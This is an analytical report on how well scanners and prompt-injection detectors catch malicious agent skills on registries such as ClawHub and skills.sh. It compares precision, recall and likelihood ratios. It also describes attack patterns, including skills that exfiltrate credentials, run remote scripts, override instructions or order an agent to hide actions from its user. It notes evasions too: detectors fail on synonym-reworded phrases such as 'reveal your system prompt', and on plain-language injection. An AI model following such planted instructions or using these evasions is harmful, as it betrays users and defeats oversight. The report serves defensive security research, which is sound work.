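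False alarms also depended on the kind of text. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench. PIGuard wrongly flagged a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Newer detectors did better. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 model trained on the kind of text agents read, flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in τ-bench. With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench.

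The texts in Liu's study that look most like a SKILL.md file are READMEs, the pages that introduce software projects on GitHub. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of README passages, but only 5.6% after Liu removed tables, badges, links and other markup. Liu left the Deepset and Fmops detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every README passage. Formatting alone can change a detector's false-positive rate, so a rate measured on emails is a poor guide to the rate on skills.

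### Commands in emails and commands in skills

Emails rarely contain sentences that tell a language model what to do, because the sender is normally writing to a person and the model's instructions come from its user. Such a sentence is therefore suspicious almost regardless of what it asks for. But people write skill files to tell an agent which files to open, which programs to run and what to disregard, so commands are normal there.

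Take a pattern that matches any command addressed to an agent, and suppose it appears in 90% of attacks. If 1% of harmless emails also contain one, a match has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 95% of harmless skills contain one, the ratio is 0.95 and a match is worth nothing. The pattern and its recall are the same in both settings, but honest authors use commands far more often in skills. (The percentages are invented. Munirathinam's false-positive rates of 0.9% on NotInject and 32% on AgentHarm are the nearest real comparison, and neither set contains skills.)

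*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces the problem to the skill format, which defines no boundary between instructions and data. Many defences need that boundary. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that three families of defences that inspect a model's internal workings depend on trusted instructions being separate from untrusted data, and work less well when they aren't.

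*AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts text into instructions that conflict with the intended task, instructions that fit it, and text with no relevant instructions. Existing detectors often treat both kinds of instructions as malicious. A benign skill consists largely of instructions that fit the task, so such a detector would flag many benign skills.

A detector needs a statement of the task to tell the two kinds of instruction apart. For an email, it can use the user's request. A registry scans a skill before any user has asked for anything, so it has only the skill's own description. If the skill is malicious, the attacker wrote that description too. An attacker who wants an agent to upload files can describe the skill as a backup tool.

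Passage detectors can still help once an agent is running. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* distinguishes instructions that a skill's author writes into SKILL.md from instructions in outside content, such as a web page, that a benign skill fetches. Commands to the agent are unusual in most fetched pages, as they are in email, so a detector could usefully check those pages. A scan of the skill before installation can't check them, because they may not exist yet.

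### Orders to hide an action from the user

Some kinds of command may be rare in honest skills. An honest author has many reasons to tell an agent to run a script, but few to tell it to keep the script secret from the user. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills on two registries, takes its title from this kind of order. If such phrases are common in attacks and almost absent from honest skills, a short list of them could have a high likelihood ratio, however many other commands a skill contains.

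The argument is plausible, but honest authors might use similar words for ordinary reasons. For example, a skill could tell the agent not to show the user raw data, or not to mention that it retried a failed download.

Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text addressed to AI agents that the site doesn't display to human readers. They confirmed 2,281 cases in issues, comments and proposed code changes. Of these, 43 (1.9%) were attacks, and two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. This shows that people hide text for harmless reasons, but it doesn't refute the argument, because text that readers can't see is different from an order to conceal an action.

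Researchers could test this directly with fairly little work by searching the whole collection for the phrases and reading every match. If 20% of malicious skills contain an order to hide something, about 31 of the 157 confirmed on the two registries would contain one. For half of the matches to be correct, no more than about 31 of the 98,223 other skills could match, or one in 3,100. At that precision, researchers would have about 60 skills to read. If they used a random sample of harmless skills instead, they would need about 9,400 without a single match to show that the false-alarm rate was low enough.

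Reviewers would have to record what each order hides and judge whether the skill is malicious from its other behaviour. Otherwise, the phrase would be used as evidence of malice in a test of whether it indicates malice. They should also count matches by publisher, because a single publisher is behind 85 of the 157 skills and could dominate the result.

The test would also need attacks written after the rule became public. Munirathinam tried this with a prompt-shield detector that recognises listed synonyms as well as exact words. He rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from the list, for example changing "reveal your system prompt" to "recite your operational briefing". The detector caught 19 of the originals and none of the rewritten versions. A fixed phrase about hiding things from the user would be at least as easy to reword.

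## Checking scanner results on whole registries

Benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of attacks than registries do. Scanning a whole registry gives a realistic proportion, but the skills aren't labelled as malicious or safe. Researchers can easily count how many skills each scanner flags. To find out how many flags are right, they have to judge each flagged skill separately, and the result depends heavily on who judges and what they are looking for.

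### Three scanners on ClawHub

The largest public record of such a scan is ClawHub Security Signals, a dataset by Koc and colleagues that covers the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. Three scanners check each skill: VirusTotal, SkillSpector with its language model switched on, and ClawHub's own static analysis, the only rule-based scanner of the three.

ClawHub's review system, ClawScan, then uses a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, to classify each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. The verdict is based on the scanner results and the skill's origin and moderation history. "Suspicious" means people should review the skill before trusting it.

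| Scanner | Skills flagged | Verdict clean | Verdict suspicious | Verdict malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | 1,355 | 3,053 | 26 |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,847 | 3,228 | 150 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 13,633 | 19,209 | 14 |
| All skills, flagged or not | 67,453 | 41,743 (61.9%) | 25,504 (37.8%) | 206 (0.3%) |

More than half of the registry's skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner. The static rules most often matched dangerous commands (1,428 skills), credentials read from the environment (1,298) and secrets written directly into a file (1,219). Only 433 skills matched a rule for prompt injection. River-levels, the canoe club's skill, would probably have been flagged for reading credentials from the environment.

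### The same flags, two precisions

Static analysis flagged 4,434 skills, of which 26 had a malicious verdict, a precision of 0.6%. The rules flagged 12.6% of the malicious skills and 6.6% of the others, for a likelihood ratio of 1.9. These alerts would give very little help to a reviewer looking for attackers.

If suspicious verdicts also count as correct, 3,079 of the same 4,434 flags are right, and precision is 69%.

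| Scanner | Precision for malicious | Likelihood ratio | Precision for malicious or suspicious | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 0.6% | 1.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| VirusTotal | 2.9% | 9.6 | 65% | 3.0 |
| SkillSpector | 0.04% | 0.14 | 59% | 2.3 |

Nearly all of the jump comes from the base rate. One skill in 327 had a malicious verdict, but 38% had a verdict of malicious or suspicious, so the odds that a skill meets the wider target before any scan are about 200 times as high. The likelihood ratio of static analysis only doubles. About 38% of 4,434 skills picked at random would meet the wider target, so 69% is a real improvement but a less impressive one than it looks.

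Recall for the wider target is also poor. Static analysis flagged only 12% of the skills that ClawScan called malicious or suspicious.

One suspicious skill in Koc and colleagues' dataset controls Radarr, a program that manages a film collection. ClawScan's summary describes it as "not malicious" but worth reviewing, because it can delete media files and make lasting changes that its description doesn't make clear. Another skill openly uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to local files. ClawScan rated it clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

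SkillSpector's figures for malicious skills are misleading because 192 of the 206 skills have no SkillSpector result. It flagged all 14 that do. Koc and colleagues report the missing results, but still treat 14 flags on 206 skills as evidence that SkillSpector looks at different risks from a malware scanner. SkillSpector also flagged half of the skills not labelled malicious, so its likelihood ratio is nearer 2 than the 0.14 obtained by counting missing results as unflagged. The higher estimate rests on only 14 malicious skills.

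Static analysis may have a similar gap, because it has no result for 1,268 skills and Koc and colleagues don't report how many of those had a malicious verdict. Its recall could therefore be higher than 12.6%. But even if it had caught all 206 malicious skills with the same number of false alarms, its precision for malice would have been only 4.5%.

### Verdicts that already include the scanners

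These calculations treat ClawScan's verdicts as the truth, but the verdicts are only silver labels. According to OpenClaw, the model that decides the verdict receives the output of all three scanners as context, so grading the scanners against its verdicts partly means grading them against their own output.

This probably makes the scanners look more accurate than they are. If static analysis raises a false alarm and the model labels the skill suspicious because of it, the false alarm counts as a correct detection. If all three scanners miss an attack and the model labels the skill safe because none of them flagged it, the miss is left out of the recall figure. Koc and colleagues also warn that SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models, which may share the same biases.

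The model's verdicts sometimes differ from the scanners' results. It classified 13,633 skills as clean despite a SkillSpector flag, and 50 as malicious although no scanner had flagged them. It classified one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings as suspicious rather than malicious. ClawHub could measure how much the flags affect the model's verdicts by having it judge a sample of skills twice, with and without the scanner results. Nobody has published such a test.

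ClawHub also uses "malicious" for more than attacks on the user. One skill with that verdict openly automates a web browser and promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry can reasonably refuse to host it, but it doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it. The 206 malicious skills include only those still public on the day of the snapshot. OpenClaw had been using VirusTotal to automatically ban publishers of known malware, so some of the easiest attacks to detect were probably already gone. A scanner that checks new uploads might therefore do better than these figures suggest.

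The circularity could get worse if developers tune scanners on the dataset. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a public version of the review system, lets researchers test their own combinations of scanners against the ClawHub data, which the project refreshes weekly. A scanner that improves on this test has become better at predicting ClawHub's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The maintainers test changes to ClawHub's production settings on a separate benchmark, SkillTrustBench, which should avoid this circularity.

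### What human readers found

Human labels avoid the problem, but people can't keep up with a registry growing at ClawHub's pace. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings in June 2026, up from 33,399 only 91 days earlier. Listings created in March and April make up 63% of the June total. Growth then slowed sharply, and the registry had 68,096 listings on 14 July.

Users did little of the checking; in June, 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the readable skills, 85% matched at least one of twelve sets of patterns for powerful capabilities, most often running shell commands (58%) or using the network (57%). A rule that matches 85% of ordinary skills can't have a likelihood ratio above about 1.2, even if it matches every attack.

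ClawHub shows results from static analysis, VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model. All three had given a clear yes or no for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them. To find out which scanner was right, the two annotators labelled 180 skills from the pool of 276 described earlier. They took 80 of the 122 skills that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 of the 154 that none had, including at least one skill for every combination of flags. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed that 69 skills deserved review and 111 did not. Each labelled skill was then weighted by the number of skills in the pool that it represented.

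| Scanner | Precision for review (95% interval) | Sensitivity, or recall | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) | 4.7 |
| Language model | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) | 3.3 |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) | 1.6 |

Static analysis has a specificity of 95.4%, which means it wrongly flags 4.6% of harmless skills. It is the most selective of the three scanners, but it misses nearly four in five of the skills that deserve review.

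The precision of 74.8% is close to the 69% from ClawScan's verdicts, which slightly supports both estimates. VirusTotal's precision, however, drops from 65% to 51%. The drop could mean that ClawScan's model relied on VirusTotal's flags, but it may have another cause because the two studies cover different skills.

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. The published rates imply that static analysis flagged about 31 skills in the pool, and that about 23 deserved review. At the pool's base rate, the precision interval for static analysis corresponds to a likelihood ratio between 2 and 18. This interval also overlaps the language model's, so the audit doesn't establish which is more precise.

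The intervals cover only the step from 180 skills to 276, and applying the results to the whole registry is more uncertain. The pool contains only skills unchanged since 20 March, but more than half of the June listings were created after that date. It is also only 0.4% of the 61,990 listings with three clear results. Scanners flagged similar shares of the pool (44%) and of those listings (39%), but nobody knows whether the flags are right equally often in both. If only 15% of the registry deserved review instead of 39%, static analysis would have a precision of 45% at the same error rates.

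The 74.8% figure also does not measure how often an alert reveals an attack, because the annotators were not judging malice. If malicious skills were as common in the pool as malicious verdicts are on ClawHub, about one of the 276 skills would be malicious. An audit of that size cannot measure precision or recall for malice.

In the audit's pool, reviewing every skill that any of the three scanners flagged mostly added work compared with using the language model alone. The published rates imply that the language model flagged about 97 skills, of which 65 deserved review. Static analysis and VirusTotal together flagged about 25 more, of which only four or five deserved review. Adding them raised recall from 61% to 65% and the false-positive rate from 19% to 31%.

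### Five scanners and the surrounding repository

Flag rates differ just as much on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the registry publishes audits from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk and hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected these audits and ran two more scanners, Cisco's and their own analysis with GPT-5.3. They also ran both on ClawHub.

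| Scanner | Flagged on skills.sh | Flagged on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Gen | 13.8% | not used |
| Snyk | 7.7% | not used |
| Socket | 3.8% | not used |
| Cisco | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| VirusTotal | not used | 36.2% |
| ClawHub's own scanner | not used | 41.9% |

VirusTotal's 36.2% is hard to reconcile with the 7.7% that Koc and colleagues found on the same registry less than three months later. The registry had grown enormously, but assuming the earlier flags stayed in place, that growth could explain the drop only if VirusTotal flagged about 1.5% of the newer skills. A change in how VirusTotal's results are converted into a ClawHub status seems at least as likely an explanation. Either way, the March flag rate would have been a poor predictor of the number of alerts in May.

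The share of skills on skills.sh that at least one scanner flagged, 19.29%, apparently covers only the registry's three partners, since the GPT-5.3 analysis alone flagged more than that. For 27,111 skills, all five scanners had a result:

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

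Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of these flags were false alarms because scanners check each skill in isolation. River-levels, for example, looks less alarming inside a repository that also holds the club's website and explains how it uses the gauge company's service.

They tested this on skills that both Cisco's scanner, at high or critical severity, and the GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. They drew 3,000 of the 8,153 such pairs of skill and repository at random and could copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then read parts of each skill, its README and up to three other files, and assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. The skill's subject matched the repository at least moderately in about 72% of cases. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious after this analysis, which cost about $24.

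Some of the other 99.5% of flags may have been correct. The 15 cases include only skills that fit their repository, where the repository itself looks suspicious, so a malicious skill slipped into an honest project wouldn't count. The model could also have missed malicious repositories, because it read only excerpts and, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can write a convincing README and some plausible code.

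Two researchers checked 20 of the repositories by hand. Two repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the remaining 18 benign. Finding no malicious repositories among 18 is compatible with a malicious share of up to 15%. The study provides good evidence that context explains many alerts, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the context check missed.

Repositories can also change hands. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories that someone else could have re-registered under the old names. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads. Any earlier scan of such a skill, with or without context, would not have covered the new owner's files.

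### When people review the alerts

A more direct way to measure precision for malice is to have people read the alerts, as *MalSkills* did. Precision was 65% overall but varied widely between registries. On ClawHub, 230 of 252 alerts were right (91%), compared with 25 of 97 on Skills Directory (26%). Precision was higher on ClawHub because it had nine times as many confirmed attacks in a collection of similar size, and because the detector raised fewer false alarms there.

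*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a scan of about 134,000 skills from three registries, in which a language model again made the final decision. Reviewers confirmed 131 of 359 flagged skills as malicious, or 36%. Including offensive security tools raises the total to 211, or 59%. The paper also gives a precision of 83%, which matches neither count and so must use a different denominator. The choice of what to count changed the result considerably here too, though far less than on ClawHub, where the wider definition covered more than a third of the registry.

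Both precisions are far above the 0.6% for ClawHub's static rules, but in both detectors a language model discards most of the harmless matches.

### Whether agreement can replace ground truth

Treating a skill as malicious when several scanners flag it, and as safe when none do, takes less work than human review but can mislabel skills.

Agreement among scanners does carry some information. If the five scanners on skills.sh had flagged skills independently at the rates in the table, all five would have flagged fewer than one of the 27,111 skills. All five flagged 33, so the scanners are responding to something in common.

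On ClawHub, SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. Koc and colleagues stress that no two scanners both flagged more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged, but this measure understates the overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills, so the measure could not exceed 13% for that pair. Some of the overlap may come from shared methods, since SkillSpector has static rules of its own.

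Agreement between scanners also helps somewhat in choosing which skills to review. Static analysis and VirusTotal both flagged 586 skills. The published counts imply that about 83% of these had a suspicious or malicious verdict, compared with 69% and 65% for each scanner's flags taken separately. The verdicts came from ClawScan, whose model received both flags as input.

Some evidence comes from another field, where human grades are available. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), two language models graded records of agents at work for signs of a flawed test. The grades the models agreed on were closer to human grades than those they disagreed on, and closer than either model's grades taken alone. That is encouraging, but nobody had written those records to deceive the models.

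The results are much weaker for finding malicious skills. Of the 586 skills that both static analysis and VirusTotal flagged, only 22 had a malicious verdict. That is a precision of 3.8%, barely above the 2.9% for VirusTotal alone, while recall falls from 73% to 11%. The likelihood ratio rises from 9.6 to about 13, but it would have reached almost 19 if the two scanners' errors had been independent.

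Legitimate skills that contain attack commands, such as penetration-testing tools, can trigger several scanners at once. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scanned 138,133 skills and found that most of the highest-scoring ones were legitimate security tools. Unanimous flags may therefore pick out the skills that most resemble attacks, whether or not they are malicious.

Requiring scanners to agree also discards correct alerts that only one scanner raises. The security company Trail of Bits published a deliberately malicious test skill that is described as summarising a spreadsheet but also prints every environment variable, including any passwords stored there. In an example run that OpenClaw published, Cisco's scanner rated the skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector recommended caution, so a rule that required both scanners to raise an alert would have let the skill through.

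The absence of flags from any scanner is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. About a quarter of the unflagged skills in Xiong and Zhang's pool deserved review. The *MalSkills* reviewers confirmed 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, registries that already ran security checks.

Agreement among scanners is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which skills to review first, but it is too poor a guide for labeling a dataset. Koc and colleagues suggest adding human labels in a later version of their dataset, concentrating on skills where scanners disagree. That would be a good use of reviewers' time, provided the sample also includes skills that no scanner flagged and the published rates are weighted as Xiong and Zhang's were. Without those weights, a dataset built from hard cases would make every scanner look worse than it is on the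 registry.

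## Choosing rules that separate attacks from honest skills

A few noisy rules can bury a scanner's useful alerts. Christopher Lusk, a security engineer who publishes as north-echo, wrote a scanner with 28 rules and ran it on a copy of ClawHub with 30,037 skills, about a month after the ClawHavoc reports. Lusk's *I Scanned 30,000 AI Agent Skills for Malware. Here's What I Found* reports 263,693 findings, two thirds of them from a single rule that matches base64, a common way of writing binary data as plain text. A rule for reverse shells, which are commands that give an attacker control of the user's machine, matched 23 skills. Nine of them were malicious, a precision of 39%.

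Lusk confirmed 43 malicious skills (0.14%), so a match with the reverse-shell rule multiplied the odds of malice by about 450. Most whole scanners have a far lower multiplier, or likelihood ratio. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four scanners using only their rules, and three had likelihood ratios between 1.7 and 3.0. An operator who can switch individual rules on and off may do much better than the ratio for the whole scanner suggests.

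### Why honest skills match

Yang and colleagues ran their detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, then read up to three findings behind each false alarm. The rule-only scanners account for 775 of these findings:

| Cause | Share of findings | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials or local settings | 48% | A phone-call skill sends its key to the service that issued it |
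| Code that looks exploitable | 17% | An example in the documentation |
| Text that sounds like an order to the agent | 14% | "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" |
| Installing software or fetching code | 10% | The official installer of SDKMAN, a tool for developers |
| Other | 11% | Invisible characters that hide nothing |

Some of the examples come from detectors that use a language model. River-levels would appear in this table twice, once for its key and once for its installer.

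Liu and colleagues traced the false alarms of Cisco's scanner to three causes. The scanner's rules match words regardless of what the code does, so `re.compile()`, which prepares a regular expression in Python, sets off a code-injection alert. The rules also treat documentation and test files like working code, so they flag a made-up key in a test as a leaked one. Finally, they flag routine maintenance, such as deleting temporary files, as sabotage. More precise rules could recognise `re.compile()` and test files, but maintenance is harder to exempt because an attacker would use the same commands.

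All 14 false matches of the reverse-shell rule were on legitimate security tools, which match because they contain the patterns they search for. But exempting security tools would be a mistake, because the largest campaign in the same scan was 12 skills posing as security scanners.

### Checking the 1.1% figure for Cisco's scanner

Liu and colleagues put the precision of Cisco's scanner at no more than 1.1% on their 98,380 skills. This is an upper limit because they assumed that the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills. But they also write that it flagged 10.7% of skills as critical, or about 10,500, which would make the limit 1.5%. A limit of 1.1% implies about 14,300 flagged skills, or 14.5%. The 1.1% limit may also include findings below critical, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A flag rate of 14.5% is plausible, since Holzbauer and colleagues found 14.0% for the same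 scanner on skills.sh.

The assumption of perfect recall matters much more. Yang and colleagues ran a recent version of Cisco's static rules on 95 of the same malicious skills, and the rules reported high- or critical-severity findings for only three. If the earlier version also caught only 3%, its precision was about 0.05%, which is worse than picking skills at random. SkillSpector's static rules caught 91 of the 95. Many of these skills may share one publisher's template, so whether a single rule matches that template could explain most of the gap between the two scanners.

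Yang and colleagues reread all 157 skills and used only the 95 in which they found clear malicious intent. They classed 34 as benign and the other 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. The two teams may have used different standards for calling a skill malicious, and Liu and colleagues also had records of what the skills did in a sandbox. But if the stricter count is right, the base rate on those registries was 0.10% instead of 0.16%, and an alert would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,035 instead of 625 to be right half the time. The figures for each rule below cover all 157 skills because nobody has published them for the 95.

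### What scanners rank highest

ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, by Rami McCarthy, compares eight scanners by the five skills that each ranked as most dangerous. Because of overlaps, this gave 35 different skills, none of them malicious. Twelve were security tools, including ClawVet, one of the scanners tested in *SkillGate*. A scanner that looks for hidden characters put four skills in its top five because of an invisible character that controls how emoji are displayed. Cisco's five were all versions of one skill that lets an agent modify itself.

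AI agents judged the skills, and no person is reported to have checked their verdicts. The scanners ran offline, without language-model review. The ranking adds up the severity of all findings, so large skills tend to rank higher. One skill had 3,255 findings, and another entry was a folder of several skills whose main file was empty. Finding no malicious skills among 35 is compatible with a precision of up to 8%, which would be good for a rule-based scanner on a registry. The comparison is better evidence that a high total score is a poor sign of malice. In a separate test on three known malicious skills, the scanner agentvet caught all three, even though its top five in the ranking were harmless, and Cisco's scanner caught none.

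A smaller audit had similar results. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector's static rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, including some they had not installed. They set aside 5,174 findings from one rule that fired on every software library bundled with two plugins, then read all 276 high and critical findings. None revealed malice, 269 were false alarms, and seven were fair warnings, for example about two old skills that told the agent to read a credentials file.

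At a base rate of 0.16%, a random set of 107 skills has an 84% chance of containing no malicious ones, so we can learn little about SkillSpector from the lack of true alerts. The audit's test of blocking is more informative. If any high or critical finding blocked installation, the rules would stop 41 of the 107 harmless items and 9 of the 10 malicious skills that the testers had planted. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.3, though the same people wrote the attacks and judged the alerts. They recommend using the findings instead of SkillSpector's overall score, which would have let four of the planted skills through. That may be good advice, but they don't report how many harmless items the score would have blocked.

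Only seven of Workloft's 276 findings (2.5%) deserved attention, whereas about 70% of ClawHub's static flags were on skills that deserved review. Part of the gap arises because ClawHub's figure counts flagged skills, while Workloft's counts individual findings. A skill with one valid concern and 20 false findings counts as one correct flag on ClawHub, but as one correct finding in 21 at Workloft. Workloft's measure better reflects the workload of a reviewer who has to read every finding.

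### Attacks that leave little for a rule to match

*SkillsMetric* (August 2026) combines more than 50 weighted patterns with checks for unusual data, suspicious flows of information, odd combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between a skill's description and its code. Its makers tested it on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they created by inserting attacks into honest skills. Detection varied enormously by type of attack:

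| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Openly dangerous commands | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| Encoded payloads | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Remote scripts | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Host destruction | 0 of 11 (0%) |

Host destruction means damaging the user's own files or settings. None of the checks flagged it, because honest clean-up scripts delete files with the same commands. A rule for deletion would bring back the false alarms about maintenance that Liu and colleagues found in Cisco's scanner. Prompt injection in plain language leaves no trace in code, and the five cases that *SkillsMetric* caught also contained code blocks.

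Several of these samples are very small. The 95% interval for prompt injection runs from about 15% to 72%, and the true rate for host destruction could be nearly a quarter even though the measured rate is zero. The low figure for remote scripts is more worrying because it rests on 29 samples and because downloading and running outside code is the most common technique in Liu and colleagues' set, used by 118 of the 157 malicious skills. Recall on real attacks might therefore be lower than the 62% measured on the test set.

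The precision and recall published in *SkillsMetric* imply a false-positive rate of about 4.8% on the benign skills, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 13. The paper also reports a much higher precision under cross-validation, without an explanation for the difference. *SkillsMetric* flagged only 1.75% of the 138,133 real skills it scanned. But this scan read only the SKILL.md files, while a fifth of the benign test skills came with scripts, which give the rules more to match.

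Security tools got most of the highest scores. The makers caution that malicious code is usually in scripts, which they had not read. Liu and colleagues' data suggest the opposite, so leaving out the scripts may have hidden fewer attacks than the makers feared.

### Comparing kinds of rule

Rules that match known malicious addresses or file hashes come closest to what a registry needs. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. The 12 fake security scanners in north-echo's audit came from ten accounts, but all contained the address of a server that the security company Bitdefender had already linked to ClawHavoc. Lusk reports no false matches for the address, and with 12 correct matches out of 12, the rule's precision is at least 78% at 95% confidence. However, a security tool that lists the address as a warning would also match.

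VirusTotal found nothing in the eight of these skills that were still online, although 23 of the 94 security vendors it draws on flagged the address itself. According to Lusk, VirusTotal doesn't look up addresses that appear in a file's text. A rule could close that gap by extracting every address from a skill and looking it up separately. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal flagged 4 of 4,000 benign skills and 21.6% of malicious ones, a likelihood ratio of 216. If those error rates held at a base rate of 0.16%, its precision would be about 26%.

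Hashes catch only exact copies. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* had collected from ClawHub, 193 remained. Hashes of those 193 would have caught the other 510, nearly three quarters of the collection. None of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills was an exact copy of another, even though 85 came from one template. Catching those 85 requires a rule that matches the lines they share, and someone has to find the first skill in a campaign by other means before writing such a rule.

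Narrow rules for behaviour can also avoid false alarms. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's static engine from its source code and counted only its "malicious" verdicts, ignoring "suspicious" ones. It flagged none of the 591 benign skills and 66 of the 886 malicious ones (7.4%). It caught 41% of the real ClawHub attacks, which accounted for 61 of the 66, but none of the malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' registries. The engine seems good at detecting attacks that ClawHub has already seen. But zero false alarms in 591 benign skills shows only that its likelihood ratio is at least about 15. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, then even with 41% recall, the engine would have to scan about 4,500 benign skills without a false alarm to show that half of its alerts would be right.

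Download-and-run commands are common in malicious skills. They appear in 75% of those Liu and colleagues studied, and in just under half after one publisher's skills are excluded. Honest installers use the same commands, so the download address matters more than the command. Lusk filtered matches for these commands by the download site's reputation and confirmed 13 malicious skills this way. Such a filter would pass river-levels if the gauge company's site had a good reputation, although the installer would still be worth checking.

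Rules for hidden characters can catch fewer attacks. Liu and colleagues labelled only 16 cases of hidden instructions, so at most a tenth of their malicious skills contain any. Ignoring the character that controls emoji would remove a large source of false alarms while missing few attacks. People who label data can also mistake invisible characters for attacks. Yang and colleagues found four skills with invisible characters that a benchmark had labelled malicious, and could identify no attack in any of them.

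Broad keyword rules are the weakest. In Yang and colleagues' test, one rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Raising its severity so that it blocks skills would catch more attacks but also reject nearly a third of honest skills. Words typical of prompt injection also cause false findings, as they do in tests on single passages. Words such as "system" or "policy" used in another sense caused 40% of the false findings about text that sounds like an order. Orders to keep something secret from the user may be a better sign, but Liu and colleagues counted only 20, so at most 13% of their malicious skills contain one. Honest skills can also contain similar wording, such as the instruction not to ask permission before "phase 3".

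### Requiring two signs at once

A rule that requires two patterns can't raise more false alarms than either would alone, but it can lose most of their recall.

Of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, 58 (37%) both read credentials and send data out. Honest skills that call an online service also do both, as the scan of *Scientific Agent Skills* showed, so a rule that flags this combination to catch theft would flag them too.

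Credential harvesting with remote execution is probably a rarer pair in honest skills, but 83 of the 88 malicious skills that match it come from the dominant publisher. A rule that requires both would miss most of the attacks by other publishers that a rule for remote execution alone would catch.

Nobody has published how many honest skills match the pair. Liu and colleagues' static stage flagged only 4,287 skills for any reason, so if the patterns match all 88, at most about 4,200 other skills can match. The pair's precision is therefore between 2% and 100%, and it reaches 50% only if no more than 88 other skills match.

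Some signs of attack rarely occur together. Of the 157 malicious skills, 110 have remote execution without instruction override, 16 have instruction override without remote execution, and only eight have both. A rule that required both signs would miss 95% of the attacks, while two separate rules would cover 134. Liu and colleagues call the two groups data thieves and agent hijackers, and they recommend a separate detection method for each. It therefore makes sense to combine signs within a group but not across groups.

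Tracing data through code is a stricter kind of combination, because it tests whether the key a skill reads is the one it sends. This should help in principle, but when *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* tested SkillFortify, pattern matching caught 250 of 270 generated malicious skills and data tracing caught none of the other 20. Data tracing would still flag river-levels, because that skill does send its key over the network.

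Combining signs across skills works badly. The scan of *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 findings against groups of skills, one of which flagged nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for leaking secrets. A library of 163 skills contains more than 13,000 pairs, so many will match by chance.

### When the rules chose the evidence

Snyk's audit seems to offer much better ratios. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published how often each detector fired on ClawHub and on their 76 confirmed malicious skills:

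| Detector | All ClawHub skills | Confirmed malicious skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded secrets | 0.7% | 32% | 46 |
| Prompt injection | 2.6% | 91% | 35 |
| Malicious code | 5.3% | 100% | 19 |
| Suspicious downloads | 10.9% | 100% | 9 |
| Unsafe handling of credentials | 7.1% | 63% | 9 |
| Unverifiable dependencies | 2.9% | 21% | 7 |
| Changes to system services | 7.6% | 39.5% | 5 |
| Untrusted outside content | 17.7% | 54% | 3 |
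| Direct access to money | 8.7% | 10% | 1.1 |

These detectors combine rules with language models, so rules alone would probably do worse. The ratios could be too low, because the ClawHub column may include the malicious skills. If it includes all 76, the ratio for prompt injection rises above 100.

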